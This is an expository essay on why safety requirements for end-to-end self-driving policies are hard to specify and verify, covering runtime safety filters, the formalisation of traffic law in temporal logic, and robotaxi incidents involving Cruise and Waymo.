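The highway network received the position of the next car as a number. An end-to-end policy receives images, so a requirement for it might begin "for every image that shows a pedestrian in the car's path". Nobody has a formula for that set of images. *CAMUS* (2019) expresses the difficulty as

$$\forall x \in\ ?,\quad \Phi?(f(x))$$

where $f$ is the network and the question marks stand for the missing set of images and the missing property.

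*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers how to define a pedestrian. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, in a standing posture, is very likely a pedestrian, but this definition leaves out a person in a wheelchair. The definition "less than eight feet tall" includes almost every pedestrian, but also most dustbins. A computer also can't apply the body-part definition to an image without definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are just as hard to write.

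Researchers therefore usually start from an example, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and prove that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel changes by a small amount. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) reports that nearly all existing work specifies correct behaviour this way. But if the pedestrian takes a step to the left, many pixels change by a large amount, and the proof no longer applies. The paper describes a chicken-and-egg problem, since engineers use machine learning when they can't write a precise definition of correct behaviour, but need one to verify the result.

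One response is to generate the images from something engineers can describe. *CAMUS* proposes including a simulator in the verification problem, so that a pedestrian is defined as whatever the simulator draws for certain settings. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a second neural network to turn a numerical description of a scene into an image, so that a perception network can be verified for a whole range of descriptions at once. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network developed by Audi that calculates a car's next waypoint from camera images. They trained an extra component to recognise whether an image has the property named in the requirement.

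These methods make a proof possible, but the proof covers only the images that the generator produces or the extra component recognises. Someone still has to show that these images match what a camera records in the street. Network size is also an obstacle. The second highway network had 32 neurons, while camera networks can have millions.

### One cycle of a safety filter

A safety filter avoids both problems because it checks only the action that the policy proposes. Suppose a car with a filter that runs every half second is 22 metres behind another car, and both are travelling at 20 m/s. As in the earlier example, the filter assumes that the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s² and that its own car can brake at 6 m/s² or more.

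The policy proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s². The RSS formula then requires a gap of 24 metres, as before, so the filter rejects the proposal. The formula requires 18 metres for holding the speed and 8 metres for braking immediately, so the filter would allow either.

Some filters, called runtime monitors, replace a rejected action with a fixed fallback, which is braking in this example. Others, called shields, choose the allowed action that the policy rates highest, so the car would hold its speed if the policy preferred that to braking. The filter repeats the check with new measurements after half a second.

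The filter allows an action only if braking at the next check would still prevent a crash. If the car starts at a safe distance, the same induction as in the RSS proof shows that it never hits the car in front. This guarantee depends only on the filter and its assumptions, so it would hold even if the policy chose its actions at random.

Engineers can therefore retrain the policy without repeating the proof. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, see this as an advantage over purely statistical arguments, in which even a slight change to the software requires recertifying the whole system. But the proof also doesn't reflect how well the policy drives, and anything the filter doesn't check remains unproved.

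Prebet and colleagues tested a monitor and a shield on their first highway network. In 1,000 drives behind a braking car, the network alone crashed 99.6% of the time. With either the monitor or the shield, it never crashed. Every drive began in a state from which the car could still avoid a collision, as the proof requires.

The proof also requires traffic to behave as the model predicts, and a shield can check this while the car is driving. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes a design in which the policy may choose any action when this check fails, because the proof no longer identifies which actions are safe. Prebet and colleagues found that their simulator differed from the model so often that the shield would have been inactive most of the time. They relaxed the check to keep the shield active, so it also acted in situations the proof didn't strictly cover.

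### Filters on end-to-end policies

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added a rule-based filter to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end policy that uses cameras, laser sensors and radar. They left the policy's weights unchanged. Their filter, which they call a guard, reads the policy's planned path, its list of detected objects, its map of the scene and the radar signals. It then applies five rules:

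- Keep a stopping distance from obstacles on the planned path, using a formula based on RSS.
- Stay within the speed limit.
- Stop for red lights.
- Yield to pedestrians.
- Limit the steering angle at high speed.

Each rule sets a limit on acceleration or steering. If the policy's command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the closest command that satisfies every limit.

The researchers tested the guard in simulation on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair present the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other uses unfamiliar ones. With the guard, the share of unfamiliar routes that the car completed cleanly rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, while the share of familiar routes fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. On Bench2Drive, another set of simulated routes that the policy already drove well, the share fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

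Patiño Idarraga and colleagues expected this pattern. The guard can only restrict what the policy does, so it helps when the policy is about to make a mistake and hinders it otherwise. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%. The Fail2Drive comparison is weaker because the success rates without the guard come from a public leaderboard and those with it from the researchers' own runs. Differences between runs could explain the one-point loss on familiar routes, but they are less likely to explain the whole gain on unfamiliar ones.

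*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) changes both the training and the final choice of path in DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner. The training adds penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily. While driving, the system takes the planner's preferred path and creates variations with slightly different headings, speeds and positions in the lane. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores every path using a map and the predicted movements of other road users, and picks the safest.

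Sural and Rajkumar tested their system on 12,146 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. They counted a plan as a catastrophic failure if it led to a collision, left the drivable area or went in clearly the wrong direction. Failures fell by 48%, from 653 to 340. Most of the improvement came from keeping the car on the road, where failures fell from 448 to 154. The benchmark's collision score hardly changed, rising from 98.2 to 98.3 out of 100. This difference may arise because a map shows where the road ends, but the system has to predict where a cyclist will go. They report only the combined effect of the new training and the choice among paths, so their figures don't show how much the runtime check achieved by itself.

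DriveSafer also offers a weaker assurance than the filter in the highway study. It picks the best available path, even if every path is dangerous, and comes with no proof that a safe one will always exist.

### Commercial designs

Waymo's driverless cars use a learned planner, and an independent onboard "validation layer" checks every path it proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios pointed out that Waymo would benefit commercially if regulators held its newer rivals to the same standard.

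Waymo calls the validation layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so its guarantee differs from that of a filter that only evaluates a formula. A computer can check a speed limit exactly, but a path's collision risk depends on what other people will do. If a learned component estimates that risk, the safety argument needs evidence of how often the estimate is wrong, as it would for the planner.

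In NVIDIA's design, a classical planner and a learned "reasoning" planner each produce a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one. The company's Matt Cragun described this design at a conference in Japan in September 2026, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). A speaker from the consulting firm PwC said at the same conference that most developers now combine written safety rules with end-to-end AI. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* likewise describes the company's learned driving model, Alpamayo, as working alongside independent safety checks.

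Arbitration keeps the car safe only if at least one of the two paths is safe and the arbitration layer selects a safe one. The filter proof would also apply if the classical planner always supplied a path that satisfied a proved constraint, and the layer chose the learned path only when that path satisfied the constraint too. If the layer instead chose whichever path scored higher, a scoring error could make it reject a safe classical path. The conference report doesn't explain how the layer chooses.

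### Errors that the policy and filter share

A filter can't brake for a pedestrian that hasn't been detected. If it relies on the same perception as the policy, one missed detection can cause the policy to propose a dangerous action and the filter to allow it, even if the filter calculates the stopping distance correctly from the data it receives.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the perception system detecting the hazard. They reduced the problem by using radar to look for any solid object, whether or not the cameras had recognised it. In one test, the policy accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard braked because the radar detected the wall. But the guard checks for obstacles only near the policy's planned path, so it still partly depends on the policy it is meant to check.

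Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes one large model that supplies the detected objects, the proposed paths and "signals for trajectory validation". A layer that uses these signals may inherit the model's mistakes even if it makes its decision separately. Waymo's cars have overlapping views of the street from cameras, lasers and radar, which makes it less likely that all three will miss the same thing. This overlap helps if one sensor fails, but it helps less if the shared model misinterprets what all three have recorded.

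*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* suggests relying less on recognition by requiring the car to avoid every obstacle, not just pedestrians. Conventional software can detect obstacles from laser and radar data. This is enough if the car only needs to avoid hitting things, but not if it has to know which obstacle is a person, for example because a person may suddenly change direction. The paper suggests that when the detector is unsure, the car could treat anything less than eight feet tall as a pedestrian, which would make it drive more cautiously.

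### Excessive caution and unsafe fallbacks

The guard from the 2026 experiments often made the car drive slowly. On the unfamiliar routes, infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more drives ran out of time. The benchmark's main score rose only from 79.5 to 80.0, because it penalises a stalled car much as it does a crash. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues say this makes the slowness look worse than it is, and they argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome.

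A delay is better than hitting a pedestrian, but stopping is not always safe, since a car that stops in fast traffic may be hit from behind. A robotaxi that often blocks the road would also be of little use, even if it never hit anyone.

Better training might reduce how often a filter has to step in. Fulton and colleagues penalised a policy whenever it proposed an unsafe action in the video game *Road Runner*. The policy performed worse and didn't learn to avoid unsafe states. Prebet and colleagues had better results with the second highway network. They exposed it to more emergency stops instead of penalising rejected actions, and it didn't crash in 1,000 tests without a filter.

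The fallback can also be dangerous. In the highway study, the car brakes if the other car is in front and accelerates if it is behind. The researchers proved each response safe with one other car on the road. With one car close in front and another close behind, braking could cause a rear-end collision and accelerating could cause a frontal one. Similarly, when the policy plans a path into the oncoming lane, the guard can stop the car but can't create a safe path that the policy never proposed.

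Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026) address conflicts between constraints in *PoSafeNet* by letting the designer rank some of them. The filter applies the constraints in an order that respects this ranking, and gives up a lower-ranked constraint only when it must to satisfy a higher-ranked one. Their proof requires that correcting for one unranked constraint doesn't break another. This condition held in their tests of robot navigation and a robot arm, but may not hold in camera-based driving, where they say the guarantees "should be interpreted as empirical".

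### Hazards that no rule mentions

None of the guard's five rules covers traffic breaks, so a car could drive past the patrol cars and still satisfy every rule, as long as it kept to the speed limit and its path was clear. The guard would be working as designed, because its designers didn't include that hazard.

Fulton and colleagues accept this limit, describing safety constraints as necessary but not sufficient for good driving and relying on the learned policy for what the constraints leave out. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues add that engineers can extend their method to more hazards. But for each new rule, someone must identify the hazard, and the car needs a signal that the hazard is present. No sensor supplies that signal for a traffic break. Some researchers instead train the filter to recognise danger, which removes the need for a written rule but also removes the formula the proof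 depended on.

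## What it means that a safety requirement cannot be stated

A safety filter enforces only the rules its designers wrote. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification covers. Intentions are often implicit and ambiguous, while a specification has to be explicit. The gap widens when a machine takes over decisions from a person who understood the context. Burton and McDermid exclude end-to-end driving from their proposals because it would raise many more open issues.

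When engineers say a requirement "cannot be stated", they may mean any of five things, some of which are easier to fix than others.

### Five obstacles

Sometimes a safety rule is missing because nobody has thought of it. An engineer who has never come across a power line lying in the street will probably not write a constraint against driving over one. ISO 21448, a car industry standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, asks developers to search for circumstances that expose a system's weaknesses, and to argue that they are unlikely to have missed many. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on how many missed circumstances are acceptable, and they expect that a system this complex will always have some. For any one hazard, though, the obstacle may be temporary, because somebody can try to write the rule once the hazard has caused trouble.

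A familiar rule may also use terms that don't correspond to any sensor reading. Drivers should slow down for a child who is about to run into the road. A laser can measure where the child is standing, but a child who is about to run and a child who is waiting for a parent may stand in the same place. Prakken (2017), in *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law*, gives a more unusual example from the Netherlands, where road users must not cut across a motorised funeral procession. People easily recognise such a procession, but a car has to identify it from sensor data.

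Other duties have what legal philosophers call open texture, which means that no definition settles how their terms apply to new cases. H. L. A. Hart's example, from 1958, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. "Reasonable care" is also open-textured. Driving at 30 km/h down a narrow street of parked cars may be careful at five in the morning and careless when a nearby school lets out. An engineer could write a rule that accounts for school hours, holidays, street parties and snow, but the list would never be complete. Even a rule that sounds geometric can be open-textured. Dutch drivers must keep to the right "as much as possible", which Prakken takes to mean as far right as is reasonable in the traffic.

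Some requirements depend on how other people react to the car. Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic laws, a driver who must give way may not continue if doing so might force others to brake or swerve abruptly. If a car pulls out 40 metres ahead of another, an alert driver behind may only need to ease off the accelerator, while a distracted one may have to brake hard. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) raise a similar problem with pedestrians in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*. They find it unclear which combinations of distance and approach speed would not look dangerous to the pedestrian.

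Finally, individually clear rules can conflict or have exceptions that nobody has listed. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let the others merge in turn. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call these rules contradictory because the regulation does not make merging an exception to the right of way. When cars collide while merging, courts often divide the blame. Dutch law has an exception whose cases cannot all be listed. Its Article 5 forbids causing danger or impeding traffic, and Prakken reads it as an implicit exception to every specific rule that would otherwise permit or require dangerous driving.

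### Traffic law in logical form

Researchers have nonetheless translated a good deal of traffic law into logic. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They first wrote the rules with abstract terms such as "safe distance", which they call codifying. They then made each term concrete, used Isabelle to check their work, and generated code that monitors whether a vehicle complies.

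Most other projects use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example

$$G(p \Rightarrow (s \; U \; q))$$

where $G$ means "always" and $U$ means "until". If $p$ stands for "a pedestrian is on the road", $s$ for "the car slows down" and $q$ for "the pedestrian is on the sidewalk", the formula requires the car to slow down whenever a pedestrian is on the road, until the pedestrian reaches the sidewalk.

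Esterle and colleagues formalised German rules for dual carriageways, leaving out pedestrians, cyclists and poor visibility. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, covered junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. Some researchers are confident that this approach can cover the whole task. *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), a tutorial on ensuring that automated vehicles comply with traffic rules, aims to provide every step. The 2023 survey by Mehdipour and colleagues is more cautious, describing the translation of entire traffic codes as a "very daunting task" and treating whether a set of rules is complete and consistent as an open question.

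### Translating one rule

Section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation requires a driver, "as a rule", to keep far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely even if it suddenly brakes. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated this requirement into temporal logic in four steps.

They began by collecting the legal sources, including court decisions and a legal commentary. They then restated the rule in precise everyday language, so that lawyers could check it. Here they had to decide what happens when another driver cuts in and makes the gap too short. They gave the car a fixed time to restore the gap. In the third step they defined the terms they needed, such as "in the same lane" and "in front of", from positions and speeds. The last step combined these terms in a formula. With shortened names, it is

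$$G\big(\text{lane}(e,o) \wedge \text{ahead}(o,e) \wedge \neg\,\text{cutin}(o,e) \Rightarrow \text{gap}(e,o) > d\big)$$

Here $e$ is the self-driving car and $o$ is any other vehicle. The term $\text{cutin}$ is true if $o$ began to cut in within the last three seconds. The formula requires that whenever $o$ is ahead in the same lane and has not just cut in, the gap must exceed

$$d = v_e t + \frac{v_e^2}{2b} - \frac{v_o^2}{2B}$$

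This is the RSS following distance without its allowance for the car speeding up during the reaction time $t$. The car and the vehicle ahead travel at speeds $v_e$ and $v_o$, and their braking rates are again $b$ and $B$.

The researchers set $t$ to 0.3 seconds, $b$ to 10 m/s² and $B$ to 10.5 m/s². If both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the formula gives a gap of 11 metres. Esterle and colleagues assumed a reaction time of one second, which would raise the gap to 32 metres. The regulation requires a sufficient distance, and both figures are estimates of what is sufficient. The words "as a rule" also allow exceptions that the regulation does not list here, whereas the formula has only one exception, for vehicles that cut in.

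Section 4(1) also restricts hard braking without a good reason, and the translation loses more of this rule's meaning. If there is no vehicle ahead, the formula treats any braking harder than 2 m/s² as unnecessary. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² for a deer on an empty motorway would therefore violate the formula. An engineer could add deer, fallen cargo and people on foot, but "good reason" is open-textured, so a list of exceptions cannot be sure to cover every case.

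Maierhofer and colleagues compared their rules with the recorded driving of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% kept the safe distance, and only 37% obeyed every rule tested. Esterle and colleagues found that roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. These figures could mean that many people drive badly or that the formulas are wrong. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate near 100% would probably indicate an error in the formula. At violation rates of 25% or 37%, the data alone cannot show which explanation is right, so somebody has to look at the driving and judge whether it was dangerous.

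### The UK Highway Code

In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) turned parts of the UK Highway Code into assertions, which are conditions a computer can check against recorded or live driving. Rule 163 tells drivers not to get "too close" to a vehicle they intend to overtake. It gives no distance, so the researchers chose the car's full stopping distance, about 22 metres at 30 mph by their formula.

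Rule 162 was harder because it requires the road to be "sufficiently clear ahead". Harper and colleagues had to model the whole manoeuvre, from pulling out to cutting back in. The distance needed depends on how quickly the car overtakes, which an outside observer may not know in advance. An assertion based on a slower manoeuvre will fail some cars that could have overtaken safely.

The method failed entirely on one clause, which warns drivers not to assume that they can follow another vehicle that is overtaking. The clause concerns the driver's reasoning, which nobody can measure from outside the car unless the car reports its own decisions. Harper and colleagues also found no way to check their translations except human review.

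### Is the vagueness necessary?

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is vague because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, so the law could not depend on exact measurements. A self-driving car records the scene around it precisely and can therefore, in their view, follow precise rules. Courts have sometimes supplied numbers. For example, German drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle, and court rulings put the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues used the same value for cars because they had no other.

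*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that legal drafters deliberately choose terms such as "due care" to keep the law flexible across situations. If so, replacing such a term with a fixed number removes flexibility the drafters meant to keep, however well the car can measure. Each explanation is probably right for different rules. A minimum speed difference loses little when it is written as a number, but a general duty not to cause danger is meant to cover situations that the precise rules miss.

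Prakken adds that good driving sometimes departs from the letter of the law. A driver may go slightly over the speed limit in a queue of cars doing the same, or cross a line to pass a stationary vehicle when nobody is coming. Prakken therefore thinks traffic rules should guide an autonomous car's behaviour but not be the only influence on it.

### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) offers a way to handle conflicts between rules, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function $r$ that gives every outcome $x$ a score $r(x) \ge 0$, where zero means full compliance and a higher number means a worse violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above it.

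Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the car is too close to stop. It can hit the obstacle or swerve across a double line. Hitting the obstacle scores 1 on the collision rule and 0 on the line rule, and swerving scores the reverse. When the rules are in a strict order, the planner compares scores on the highest rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. The collision rule ranks higher, so the car swerves.

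If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car must either hit the obstacle in its lane or swerve into the vehicle. Censi and colleagues suggest giving priority to avoiding crashes that would be the car's own fault over avoiding crashes that others cause, in which case the car stays in its lane. Some people would prefer to minimise injuries no matter who is at fault, and a rulebook can express that too. The choice between these priorities has to come from outside the formalism, and Censi and colleagues would ideally leave it to national regulations based on public debate.

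One ranking of rules may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a rulebook benchmark, lets the order vary with context, for example around emergency vehicles or at busy junctions where hesitation can confuse other drivers. Uncertain perception also makes a ranking harder to apply. Mehdipour and colleagues consider a car that must keep clear of both pedestrians and parked vehicles, with pedestrians ranked higher. If the car recognises parked vehicles more reliably than pedestrians, it is unclear whether it should avoid a definite parked van or a possible person. A rulebook therefore settles the conflicts its writers foresaw, provided the car can tell which rules apply.

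### Translation by language models

Manual translation is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. Zin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line, into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The model translated 15 rules correctly when the instructions took it through identifying who must do what, describing the scene and then writing the logic. With worked examples but without those steps, it translated 12 correctly.

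GPT-4.1 was an old model when the paper appeared, and newer ones might get more of the twenty right, but some of the difficulties are not errors of translation. For open-textured terms, the model tended to write conditions such as "safe distance" without specifying a distance. Zin and colleagues conclude that a model cannot set such thresholds without outside data or a policy decision. One rule allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases". The researchers marked its translation as correct, but a computer can't apply it until somebody decides which cases are exceptional. The model also did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

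*SanDRA* uses traffic rules that people have already formalised instead of asking the language model to formalise them. It warns that a model may interpret traffic rules ambiguously if they appear in its prompt.

### From missing rules to the limits of verification

The difficulties above support a general argument about what verification can show:

1. Verification needs a predicate, a condition that is either true or false, which engineers fix in advance over measurable quantities.
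2. Some duties of a safe driver match no such predicate throughout the operational design domain.
3. A car can therefore satisfy every predicate in its specification and still fail in one of these duties, so verified satisfaction does not entail safety.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about unmatched duties. Let $m(s)$ be the list of quantities that the specification uses to describe a situation $s$, such as positions and speeds, and let $\varphi(m(s), a)$ be the condition that an action $a$ must meet. Suppose a child stands at the same distance from the kerb in two situations. In $s_1$ the child is holding a parent's hand, and in $s_2$ the child is watching a ball roll into the road. The listed quantities are equal, $m(s_1) = m(s_2)$, so the condition must either permit driving past at 40 km/h in both situations, which is careless in $s_2$, or forbid it in both, although it is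 acceptable in $s_1$.

An engineer can add the ball and the parent's hand to the list. This separates the two scenes, but the same problem returns with a child who is being chased or has seen a friend across the street. Nobody has proved that the list can never be complete, but a safety argument doesn't need that proof, because the manufacturer has to show that the specification is adequate. Until someone can show that the list is complete, a proof that the car satisfies it leaves part of the safety claim unsupported.

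Verification can still rule out particular kinds of crash, but a list of such proofs does not show that a policy drives safely unless there is also reason to think the list covers what matters.

### A stricter constraint

One reply is that a constraint doesn't have to match a duty exactly. If $S$ is the set of safe actions in a situation and $V$ is the set the constraint allows, the car is safe whenever $V$ lies inside $S$, even if $V$ is much smaller. For example, engineers don't need to define "about to run" if the car slows to walking pace near every child, though it will often drive more slowly than necessary.

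This is a good answer wherever some action is safe on every interpretation of the scene, but it fails when caution is itself dangerous. Suppose a dark object lies in a motorway lane, with vehicles on both sides and a lorry following closely. If the object is a block of concrete, braking hard may be the lesser risk. If it is an empty bag, braking hard creates the danger. A constraint that refers only to the object's size and position can't require the right action in both cases, and tightening it to prevent one mistake makes the other more likely.

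Traffic law reflects this problem. German drivers may not stop on a motorway or, without good reason, drive so slowly that they impede traffic. Prakken describes how California police stopped a Google self-driving car for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. The car was mainly a nuisance in that case, but the California rule shows why a general cap is hard to defend as a constraint. The rule forbids driving slowly enough to block normal traffic unless the low speed is "necessary for safe operation", so the driver has to judge when caution is justified.

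How well a stricter constraint works therefore depends on the operational design domain. A shuttle that runs at 15 km/h on a quiet campus can stop almost anywhere at little risk, and a few conservative constraints may cover most of what could go wrong. The same approach works much less well for a car on a motorway.

### Codifying the unwritten rules

Mobileye argues in *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) that informal driving rules can be codified. Its opening example is a driver who has the right of way at a junction but keeps a foot over the brake. Another driver fails to yield, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. A driver who relied on the written rules alone might have hit one of them. The company maintains that the five rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety capture the intuition that prevented a collision, and that a car following them will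 never cause an accident. It has invited outsiders to find a scenario that such a car could not handle.

Mobileye is right that safety rules can be codified further than many people would expect. The following-distance formula, for example, turns a vague instruction into something a computer can check. But somebody still has to choose the numbers, such as the braking values in that formula. To be cautious near a parked van, a car must assume how fast a person might emerge from behind it, and an assumed speed that is sensible outside a primary school may be too high beside a warehouse wall. Mobileye presents the adjustable values as an advantage, since one country may want longer gaps and another smoother traffic.

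The company's challenge also concerns dangerous situations and accidents, but some failures of care involve neither at first. A car could approach a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h and brake at the last moment that still lets it stop in time. It would satisfy a rule about stopping distance, but a person about to cross might reasonably step back, or stumble while hurrying out of the way. An engineer could add a rule about braking early, but setting its threshold would require knowing what frightens pedestrians, which is the problem that Mehdipour and colleagues left open.

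### A classifier is also a predicate

The most technical objection is that a trained neural network can itself be a predicate. After training, a network that labels scenes as dangerous or safe is a fixed function of pixels, which are measurable, and its output is either yes or no. If engineers train such a network to recognise a child who is about to run out, they have a predicate fixed in advance over measurable quantities, and the premise about unmatched duties seems to be false. Censi and colleagues already allow for this in rulebooks, where the function that scores a violation may come from data.

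This objection is correct, so "cannot be stated" should mean "cannot be stated independently of a learned model or human judgement". Engineers can, at least in principle, verify a car against the classifier, but this proves only that the car acts safely whenever the classifier is right. People can read a distance formula and argue about whether it is the condition they want, but they can't read a classifier's weights that way, so they have to judge the classifier by its outputs.

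*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) combines written rules with learned recognition. It encodes parts of the UK Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority. The rule for following distance multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of several factors for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. A separate vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, identifies facts about the scene, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting to cross. A logic program then uses these facts to determine which rules apply and whether the car's proposed action satisfies them.

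The researchers rewarded a learned driving policy for obeying the rules while staying close to expert driving. In simulated scenes not used in training, the policy passed 97.6% of rule checks, up from 92.9%, with no recorded violations of the priority rule. The vision-language model also supplied the facts for this evaluation. If it missed a pedestrian at a crossing, the priority rule would not apply and the evaluation would record no violation. The result is therefore good evidence that the policy learned to follow the rules in scenes as the model described them. To show that the policy also yields to real pedestrians, engineers would need to know how often the model misses them, which they can learn only by comparing its answers with scenes that people have labelled.

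## Road incidents that test whether missing rules can be added

When a specification omits a hazard that nobody foresaw, engineers can add a rule after the first accident. Robotaxi companies have changed their software this way several times since 2023. Four of these cases can be used to judge how well this works, because public records describe both the failure and the repair.

### The Cruise pedestrian dragging

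On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

In a November 2023 recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise said the car moved the second time because its software mistook the crash for a side impact, and the car was designed to pull over after some crashes instead of staying put. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that a side camera had recorded the woman's legs but that the software did not classify or track her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed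 an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

"Don't move while someone may be under the car" is a short rule that few people would dispute. The car broke it by trying to clear the traffic lane, which is usually sensible because a stopped car there can cause another crash. The main failure was in perception, as the software misinterpreted the collision and lost track of the person. But judgement also mattered, because a human driver who had felt a bump and could no longer see the pedestrian would have suspected that the person was under the car.

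Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar crash. It estimated that without the change, a comparable crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The change never had a proper test on the road, because California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless rides had resumed.

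### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas has a clear rule that drivers who meet a school bus with its red lights flashing must stop and stay stopped. Starting in September 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus but then drove past it while its signals were still on.

Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that stop them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes classify itself as being in the way and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped.

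On this account, two reasonable aims conflicted and the car prioritized the wrong one. The update corrected the priority, but the violations continued. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations that school year, including five after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and an NHTSA official followed up on the request in an email (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

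A later incident had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on 12 January 2026. It then asked remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had stopped correctly, but the signals were not recognised, a task it had handed to a person, so a better ranking of its aims would not have corrected the agent's answer.

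In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), but that period was much longer than the two months before the update, so this doesn't show that the rate rose. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened in the first case that Waymo traced to the fault.

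### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek (TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*).

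The car had detected the hazard but responded wrongly. The obvious rule, to stay out of deep water, is hard to apply because deep water can look much like a shallow puddle from above. A car that stopped for every sheet of water would avoid floods, but it might be hit from behind on a fast road in the rain.

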